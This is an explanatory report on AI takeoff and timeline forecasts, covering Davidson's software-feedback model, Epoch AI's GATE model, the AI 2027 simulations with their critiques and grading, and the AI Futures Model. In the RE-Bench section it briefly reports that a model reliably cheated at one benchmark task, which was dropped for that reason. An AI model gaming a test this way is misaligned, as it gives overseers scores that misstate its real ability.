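The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research a year. The extra effort needed, divided by the extra speed, gives

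time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even with AI doing all the work. Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.35 times as long when r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain (about ten doublings) takes roughly six years with r = 1.2 and more than fifty with r = 0.7. With r = 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years, so it must stop applying at some point.

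Davidson estimated that each doubling in spending yields 1.25 doublings in efficiency (r = 1.25), which makes each doubling in efficiency take 0.87 times as long as the last. He thought the first doubling after full automation would take a month or less. On those numbers, software would become a thousand times more efficient in about six months. He thought software alone would more likely than not produce this kind of acceleration.

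The calculation leaves out experiments. Suppose that doubling AI labour raises research effort only by a factor of 2^a, because the chips available for experiments stay the same. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r × a is greater than 1. With r = 1.2, a has to be above 0.83. If labour and experiments contribute equally, a is 0.5 and each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last. If more labour adds nothing without more experiments, a is 0 and each doubling takes 1.78 times as long.

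Nobody has a good estimate of a. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can substitute for experimental computing, but a later paper they both co-wrote describes their findings as inconclusive. Experiments do use a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs accounted for only 10%.

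More efficient algorithms should let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, but this helps only if small experiments show what will work in a large model, and often they may not. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10^15 operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers who tested it only on the small run would badly underestimate the algorithm. The note discusses a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which attributes most of the apparent progress in training language models to a few such algorithms.

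DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is evidence for both sides. Its final training run took less than a tenth of the chip hours of Meta's Llama 3.1, on less powerful chips, largely thanks to better algorithms. But Epoch AI pointed out that the most important of those algorithms work best at large scale. Researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind simply because their computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

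### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiplied three quantities: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. The *RSI Simulator*, from the investment firm Paradigm, lets visitors try the model in a game and an explorer.

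The second quantity has the same role as r, and the paper puts it at 1 because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, the economists measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on a common scale from their benchmark results, and estimated it at about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 when an extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

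To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speedup. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speedup. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which appears to be too low for the loop to sustain itself. The economists think even 9% is probably too high, since the fourfold figure is the staff's own assessment and labour is only one part of research.

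This verdict depends heavily on averaging the gain over all 16 points. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last nine, the return over those nine would have been about 15%. The verdict also depends on how fast algorithms improve. One estimate in the paper's list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% return would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

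In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration does not take into account METR's later estimate, from November, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, published by the research group Forethought, as evidence that earlier software discoveries do not, by themselves, make new ones come fast enough for growth to accelerate. A takeoff driven by software would need AI to supply the additional research effort.

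Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the previous year's models.

That help may be uneven. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect AI agents to do well where they can test ideas cheaply, for example in prompting or the software around a model. They expect less in pre-training, the long first stage of training, where testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of a model and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and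 then stall until AI or people improved the other half.

A lasting acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. AI would then fall well short of Davidson's milestone, because it still could not do many of the cognitive tasks in the economy.

### Why both models gave late dates

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data on recent training runs. In 2026 Scott Alexander used the comparison in Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's and Davidson's models both gave dates that now look too late. The predicted rates in this table follow from the models' central assumptions, using Cotra's spending trend after 2025 and Davidson's rates before "wake-up".

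| Yearly growth | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9x | 1.9x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 2.5x | 10.7x |

Alexander mainly blamed algorithmic progress, which accounts for a little over half of the difference in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Part of the rest arose because neither forecaster had allowed for companies training their largest models for longer.

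Davidson took his rate of algorithmic progress from Cotra, so the two models are not independent evidence that this progress is slow. Most measurements he knew of showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed her in using two and a half years, as a deliberately conservative assumption. He noted that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

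Later research found that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Alexander argued that Cotra's main source, the AlexNet study, was a poor guide to progress at the frontier because it measured an easy task, where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra made the error worse by assuming a slower rate than the study's, but this was not the main cause, since even the study's trend would have given growth of only 1.7x a year.

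The growth rates explain more of the delay than the missing feedback does. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, 11.5 orders of magnitude short of his best guess for full automation. Without any help from AI, closing that gap takes 29 years at 2.5x growth a year and 11 years at 10.7x. Alexander similarly argued that adding the feedback had moved the median only to 2043, which still looked late, and that AI had barely begun to improve itself.

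Companies cannot raise their spending this quickly for long, so the 11-year figure is probably too short. For a more careful estimate, Crox entered the new growth rates into the playground, which moved the central date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He then lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, based on his guess that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, the date moved to late 2028. Crox thought the new growth rates were uncontroversial but the new requirement was open to debate, because the share of research tasks that AI could automate in 2024 might have been anywhere from 1% to 10%.

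## GATE: simulating investment and the wider economy

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, calculates how much is spent on AI over time. Investment rises when future automation looks valuable enough to pay for, which can be years before AI does much useful work. In Bio Anchors, by contrast, spending follows a fixed timetable, and in the Full Takeoff Model it speeds up once AI passes a preset threshold.

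An imaginary "social planner" makes the decisions. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, AI chips, chip research and software research. The planner also divides the available computing between training AI and running it. The goal is to maximise the lifetime well-being of an average household, which *GATE* defines as

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

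Here t is time in years, c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which people discount the future (5% a year by default) and g is population growth (0.25%). The last symbol, η, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar a little over a third as much. No formula gives the best plan, so the software starts from a guess and keeps adjusting it until it can't improve it further.

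### From money to effective compute

The first module turns spending into effective compute:

dC/dt = s × C − δ × C + I × H × S

C is the effective compute available per year, and dC/dt is how fast it grows. S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025, and s is its yearly growth rate. δ is the share of chips that wear out each year, 30% by default. I is the yearly value of new chips at normal prices, and H is the number of operations a dollar's worth of chips can perform per year, initially 10^18. Better hardware improves only newly bought chips, while better software also improves those already in use.

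Research spending raises both S and H. For software, the growth rate is

s = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is yearly spending on software research, λ is how much extra spending helps, φ is how much harder each further gain becomes, and θ sets the initial growth rate to 70% a year. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%. The ratio λ/φ has the same role as r in Davidson's model, and the defaults of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware are close to his estimates. Growth slows further as software nears a limit of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency, and hardware has its own limit.

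Buying chips quickly is expensive because their makers need specialised equipment and take about two years to build a factory. GATE represents this with adjustment costs, which raise the price of new chips when the planner buys faster:

actual cost ÷ normal cost = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is the year's purchases as a share of the existing stock, a is the time it takes to expand production without much strain (two years), and χ is how steeply costs rise (4). If the planner buys chips at a rate of half the existing stock per year, the chips cost 3.75 times the normal price. At a rate equal to the whole stock they cost 10 times as much, and at twice the stock 39 times. Spreading purchases over several years is therefore much cheaper, so even a planner with trillions of dollars to spend cannot build all the computing at once.

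### From effective compute to automated tasks

The second module works out what share of the world's work AI could do. It lines up all economically useful tasks, physical ones included, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. The share that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C* − log T + Δ) ÷ Δ

f₀ is the share at the start, about 10%. T is the training compute needed for every task, by default 10^36.5 effective operations, a figure based on Cotra's estimates. Δ is the number of orders of magnitude between the point where automation starts to increase and the point where it is complete. C* is the size of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because AI can do more if it thinks for longer. Logarithms are to base 10. The formula applies while C* is between T ÷ 10^Δ and T; below that range f stays at f₀, and above it f is 1.

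Under the default settings Δ is about 6, so automation starts to increase at around 10^30.5 operations, and each further factor of ten adds about 15 percentage points. Longer thinking can make up for as much as 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, so a training run of 10^28 effective operations is enough for automation to start increasing. That is about 200 times the largest run at the start of 2025.

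Even when AI can automate a task, doing so may take a lot of computing. GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the computing assigned to it by the computing needed to match one person. Matching one person takes between 10^15 effective operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest, plus extra for tasks that AI can manage only by thinking longer. GATE assumes that a total of 10^28 operations a year was available for running AI in early 2025. If all of it went to one task, it could supply ten trillion workers for the easiest but only 10,000 for the hardest.

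### From tasks to output and back

The third module is a standard economic growth model with digital workers added:

Y = A × E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ, where E = (∫ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. A is general productivity, which GATE holds constant. The exponents α (0.35) and μ (0 by default) set how much K and F contribute to output. E is effective labour, which combines the work xᵢ done on every task i. This work includes that of both people and digital workers on tasks that AI can do, but only that of people on the rest.

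The parameter ρ sets how easily more work on one task can make up for too little on another. In GATE it must be negative, so the tasks that still need people hold back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If AI labour is unlimited on a share f of tasks and people move to the others, effective labour rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1). At the default ρ of −0.65, the factor is about 2.5 when AI does 30% of tasks and 5.8 when it does half.

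The three modules form a loop. If the planner puts more money into chips and software, and the largest training run grows from 10^28 to 10^29 effective operations, the share of tasks AI can do rises from 10% to 25%. With capital unchanged and plenty of digital workers, output could rise by up to 35%, or nearly $40 trillion a year in an economy of $110 trillion. If the planner again invests a fifth of the gain in AI, that provides almost $8 trillion more a year for the next expansion.

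### The default run

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner in the default run starts by investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The big AI companies had spent roughly $200 billion the year before. Potlogea and Ho explain that the planner will pay a great deal to automate work sooner because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year.

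In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho considered the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They treated the default run as an illustration of how AI could affect growth, and Epoch AI does not present GATE's output as its own forecast.

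The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) tried different settings for the model in a podcast episode about it, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell recalled that the default run reached full automation in 2035 or 2040. They first lowered the "FLOP gap fraction", which sets Δ as a share of the distance between the largest training run in 2025 and T. Reducing it from 55% to 40% delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028 and also delayed full automation slightly. At the lower setting, automation starts at about 10^32 operations instead of 10^30.5, so AI contributes less before full automation.

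Raising T to 10^41, the highest value the website accepts, had a much larger effect on full automation, delaying it until the second half of the century. Growth still accelerated early because Δ is a fraction of the distance to T, so the starting point for automation moves by only about two orders of magnitude. Benzell found growth of 10% a year by 2030 even with the most pessimistic settings he could enter. He and Fradkin put the odds of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and Benzell complained that the model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff.

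GATE also has optional settings that make investment less attractive. One lowers the return the planner expects from research, because companies capture only part of the benefit. Another makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. Potlogea and Ho set the expected return to a tenth of its actual value and gave even odds that automation would stop at 30%. Simulated AI investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, almost entirely because of the uncertainty. They then stopped workers from changing tasks as well. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% around full automation.

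### What the model is for

A user can cap the size of training runs, tax chips or subsidise research, then see how the planner's investments and the timing of automation change. The direction of the change is more informative than the date in either run, because the planner starts out investing far more than the real world does. Epoch AI also recommends using GATE for broad patterns and warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan at extreme settings.

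The planner chooses investment to maximise consumption and gives no weight to accidents, misuse or political instability, so the investment it chooses is not a recommendation either. Potlogea and Ho concluded that the world may be investing too little in AI, but added that this has to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

GATE omits several constraints, which makes automation look easier than it may be. It assumes that training data never runs short and that digital workers can replace people in physical jobs without robots. It also assumes that developers can keep enlarging training runs, although delays in moving data between chips could severely limit runs somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 physical operations. GATE's default requirement for full automation is about 10^30 physical operations, within that range, even at the software limit and with the maximum benefit from longer thinking.

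Other omissions have the opposite effect. AI in GATE improves chips and its own software but does not speed up science or raise productivity elsewhere in the economy. Adding these effects could make growth accelerate without limit, which would make the planner's problem very hard to solve. Some AI researchers also object that software in GATE cannot improve much faster than the economy grows, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

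### What economists dispute

Benzell doubted that a single rational planner represents rival countries and companies well. Because competing laboratories repeat one another's work, he suggested dividing training compute by five, though he thought this might delay automation by only a year. He also argued that people who expect to be rich may save less now, leaving less money to invest. Fradkin thought the more important problem was that companies capture too little of the benefit of their research, which would lead them to invest too little.

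Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid guessing how AI markets will work. As a result, GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates to check against real markets. Switching on the settings for uncertainty and research returns addresses part of the objection, but investment stays far above real levels. Potlogea and Ho said they could not identify the main reason for this gap and acknowledged that investors might see important flaws in the model. The gap is a serious weakness because calculating investment is GATE's main advance.

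The economists also objected to the link between computing and automation. Fradkin said that nobody knows the right value for the FLOP gap, yet changing it changes the results. Epoch AI agrees that the evidence is weak and lists the FLOP gap among the most influential parameters, along with the training requirement and the returns to research.

Benzell's objection to how GATE combines tasks is harder to answer. The model uses the same ρ for every pair of tasks, so hedge trimming and bus driving substitute for each other exactly as well as any other two. Benzell contrasted a podcast and its transcript, which people can enjoy separately, with washing and cutting hair, where one step follows the other. Epoch AI accepts that a single fixed number is a simplification. It based the default on a survey of how easily capital substitutes for labour in the United States economy, not how easily one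 task substitutes for another. GATE also has a fixed list of tasks, so people never find new kinds of work.

Epoch AI suggests setting a maximum level of automation, such as 80%, to account for tasks that AI may never be able to do. It says the results are generally similar up to that point, provided the maximum is high enough. GATE's formula shows how much this depends on ρ and on whether workers can change jobs. The table gives the largest possible increase in effective labour if AI labour is unlimited on 80% of tasks and people must do the other 20%.

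| Value of ρ | Workers move to the remaining tasks | Workers cannot change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (default) | 59x | 12x |
| −5 (strictest allowed) | 6.9x | 1.4x |

Potlogea and Ho found that very fast growth usually occurred even with stricter values of ρ. They think anyone who puts the chance of such growth this century below 1% or above 99% is probably overconfident. In their runs, however, AI eventually learns to do every task. If a fifth of tasks always need people, effective labour can rise by only about 40% in total under the strictest settings, which is too little for a lasting boom. Those settings are extreme, but a sceptic who thinks the economy is closer to them than to the defaults could accept the rest of GATE and still expect modest growth.

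## The AI 2027 coding forecast and its critics

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, covered much less of the economy than GATE does. It started from the coding tasks that AI could already do and estimated how long AI would take to do the rest. It used two simulations, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch supplied their own numbers for the second.

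The AI 2027 forecast predicted when a company would first have a superhuman coder. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would need 6,000 such agents. The agents only have to carry out experiments, and people can still decide which ones are worth running. The forecast assumed no war or pandemic, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

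### METR's trend as the main input

Both simulations relied on the time horizons METR had just published. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, and the 80% horizon about every 7.5 months. From 2024, the 50% horizon had doubled every 3.5 months, but METR had few data points for that period. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a 10% chance that it was below 2.5 months and a 10% chance that it was above 9.

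By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 5.5 and 6 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Lifland returned to 4.5 months because of the same new METR measurements that led Kokotajlo to cut his figure in April 2026.

The trend is much harder to check at the task lengths that matter most for the forecast. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, or 20,000 working hours, which is 1,250 times METR's limit.

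### Extending the trend

The first simulation extends METR's trend until it reaches the required horizon. It then adds the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts a little because companies' internal models are better than the ones METR had tested. The table gives the medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
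| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Time to cut cost and raise speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
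| Lead of internal models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speedup of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5x (2.5 to 40) | 5.5x (2 to 20) |

The forecasters disagreed most about the required horizon. Lifland thought a horizon of about six months would be enough on real work if the human times came from the best engineers, working with strong incentives. He raised this to ten years for METR's own tasks and human times.

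Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, that is 73 months, which gives a date of spring 2031. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes about 10 doublings, or 45 months, which gives a date of late 2028.

The simulation gave earlier dates than this, partly because it let AI speed up research along the way. It gradually raised the rate of algorithmic progress from about 1.1 times the normal rate to the final value in the table. In the model, algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing for the other half, so making algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

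### Adding up the gaps

An AI with a long horizon on tidy test tasks might still fail at a real company's work. The second simulation, which Lifland trusted more, is meant to account for this. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of METR tasks in AI research engineering that let the AI check its score as it works. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

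People typically scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI scored about 0.6. The forecasters counted the benchmark as beaten at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. From there, they estimated how many months each remaining gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch's figures here combine two forecasters' estimates.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
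|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulated totals tend to be higher because a very long gap raises the sum more than a very short gap lowers it. AI's help with research then shortens the wait, while slower growth in computing and research staff from about 2028 lengthens it.

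These estimates involved a lot of judgment, as the one for the feedback gap shows. AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, and much real work offers no such score. Jurkovic guessed that letting an AI make repeated scored attempts was worth four to eight months of progress, and that this was about a third of the full gap. That put the full gap at 12 to 24 months, but he expected AI to have closed about half of it by then, leaving 6 to 12. He also looked at how far AI lagged on METR's messier tasks, which gave 15 months for short tasks and 7 for long ones. His median was 3 months, below both calculations, although his range went up to 18.

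FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* but put its own median more than eight years away. *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the method itself, arguing that people are bad at listing in advance the abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply acknowledged this risk but argued that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work. The simulation's "anything else" row is an allowance for such gaps, and FutureSearch's allowance was almost three times as large as Lifland's.

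### The scenario's year and the forecasters' medians

| Forecast from April 2025, median (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Adding up the gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

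In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of these all-things-considered medians. But 2027 was still one of the most likely single years in the simulations. The distribution from Lifland's second simulation peaked in 2027, even though its median was December 2028.

The forecast supported the claim that 2027 was plausible, but the forecasters thought a later date was more likely than not. Lifland's overall median was later than the median from either of his simulations because he expected the factors they left out to cause more delay than acceleration.

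### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the simulations and their code. Much of it concerned the runs in which doublings get faster. In those runs each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for n doublings, before counting any help from AI, is

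4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025.

That limit does not depend on the starting horizon. On this curve, AI reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold in about 37 months. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, it would have needed about 36 more doublings but reached the threshold only eight months later. The forecast therefore seems to depend very little on how capable AI is today.

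In December 2025, the AI Futures Project argued in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Under that rule, an AI starting with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to complete its first doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This deals with the odd result, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

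The date depends heavily on that percentage. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the infinite horizon would be 90 months away; at 15%, it would be 30 months away. The April simulation used 10% in every run where doublings got faster. Past data were not enough to determine the date. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

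The group's main argument for a curve of this kind, which METR had also made, comes from the definition of a time horizon. If an AI can do at least 80% of the tasks that people can do, however long those tasks take, its 80% horizon is infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the trend must speed up at some point.

Lifland added that long tasks depend on a shared set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires more of the same planning. He therefore expected later doublings to be easier.

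The argument from the definition is good evidence that the curve eventually bends, but it does not establish whether the bend comes at a horizon of days or decades. The group accepts that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. Lifland tried to test the curve's shape by estimating how hard various doublings would be before working out what his answers implied. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when comparing hours with weeks, and about 30% when comparing weeks with years. By his intuitions, the published curve sped up too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. The group conceded that its thinking in April had been underdeveloped, but still concluded that Lifland should have given faster doublings a probability higher than his original 45%.

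### Errors in the code and the graph

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI had slowed research down a few years earlier, compared with using no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the code raised AI's contribution over time. Halfway between a speedup of 1.1 and one of 8.5, Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the parts above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

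The code took the geometric mean of the whole numbers instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

This made AI far too helpful in the middle of each run. Correcting it moved the median nine months later.

A second problem involved RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve predicted that AI would beat the benchmark in 2026. The simulation instead drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The group agreed that it should have explained this more clearly, but defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment.

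titotal objected as well to a graph of rising time horizons that the group had shared widely, because the model had not produced it. The group had drawn a simplified curve to illustrate the scenario, and later found a bug in that too. It apologised, but pointed out that the graph had shown higher horizons for 2025 than the model's central run. Comparing new AI systems with the graph had therefore made the forecast look less accurate than it was.

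Lifland had already revised both simulations in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change made further software improvements harder to find as research accumulated, which delayed the first simulation's forecast by 13 months and the second's by 8. He also made faster doublings more likely at longer horizons and allowed for uncertainty about how much faster they get. His median forecasts moved to February 2029 for the first simulation and March 2030 for the second.

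Fixing titotal's bug as well moved the first simulation's median to November 2029, 27 months later than the original. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, and in December it replaced the simulations with the AI Futures Model.

A 30% chance still supports the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. But the median moved by more than two years after a few corrections, so it is much weaker support for any particular date, and the range of 2025 to 2039 that Lifland first published around it did not show how much could change.

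titotal's broader conclusion was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that decisions involve a guess about timelines whether or not anyone writes it down. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI will not make the degree worthless too soon. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed the technical criticism but found that titotal had in places demanded too close a match with past data. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* also praised the detailed work and thought titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

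### Grading the scenario

The scenario included enough numerical predictions for its authors to check it against events. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were accurate, including that coding agents would be useful but unreliable. The leading American company was at most two months ahead in the race, compared with the three to nine months the scenario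 had suggested.

The grade for time horizons depended on which curve the group used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph showed.

AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind the forecast, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this effect directly, so the grade compares one educated guess with another.

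The overall grade also depended on how the group combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, so the group averaged by category to keep computing from dominating the grade. A plain average of the 15 results is 75%, and the median is 84%.

The group converted the grade into dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin at 32 months and end at 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

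In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match, without allowing for slower growth, would put the start of the takeoff between the spring and autumn of 2027.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's acceleration of research, one of the measures that had lagged in the first grading, was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

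## The AI Futures Model, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* simulations with the AI Futures Model, which simulates a leading AI company's progress from today's coding assistants to superintelligence. The model starts from METR's time horizon and adds a research loop like the one in Davidson's model. The group revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026.

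### Three stages

In the first stage, AI gradually takes over the company's coding until it becomes an Automated Coder. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. To get there, AI needs research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. It may become Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, before reaching superintelligence, the last milestone. Superintelligence is defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

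The same equations apply throughout. In outline, the research effort that raises software efficiency is

research effort = research taste × experiments completed

The number of experiments depends on human and AI coding labour and on the chips set aside for experiments. Software efficiency rises as research effort accumulates, and each further gain takes more effort than the last. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and its taste improves, and both changes add to research effort.

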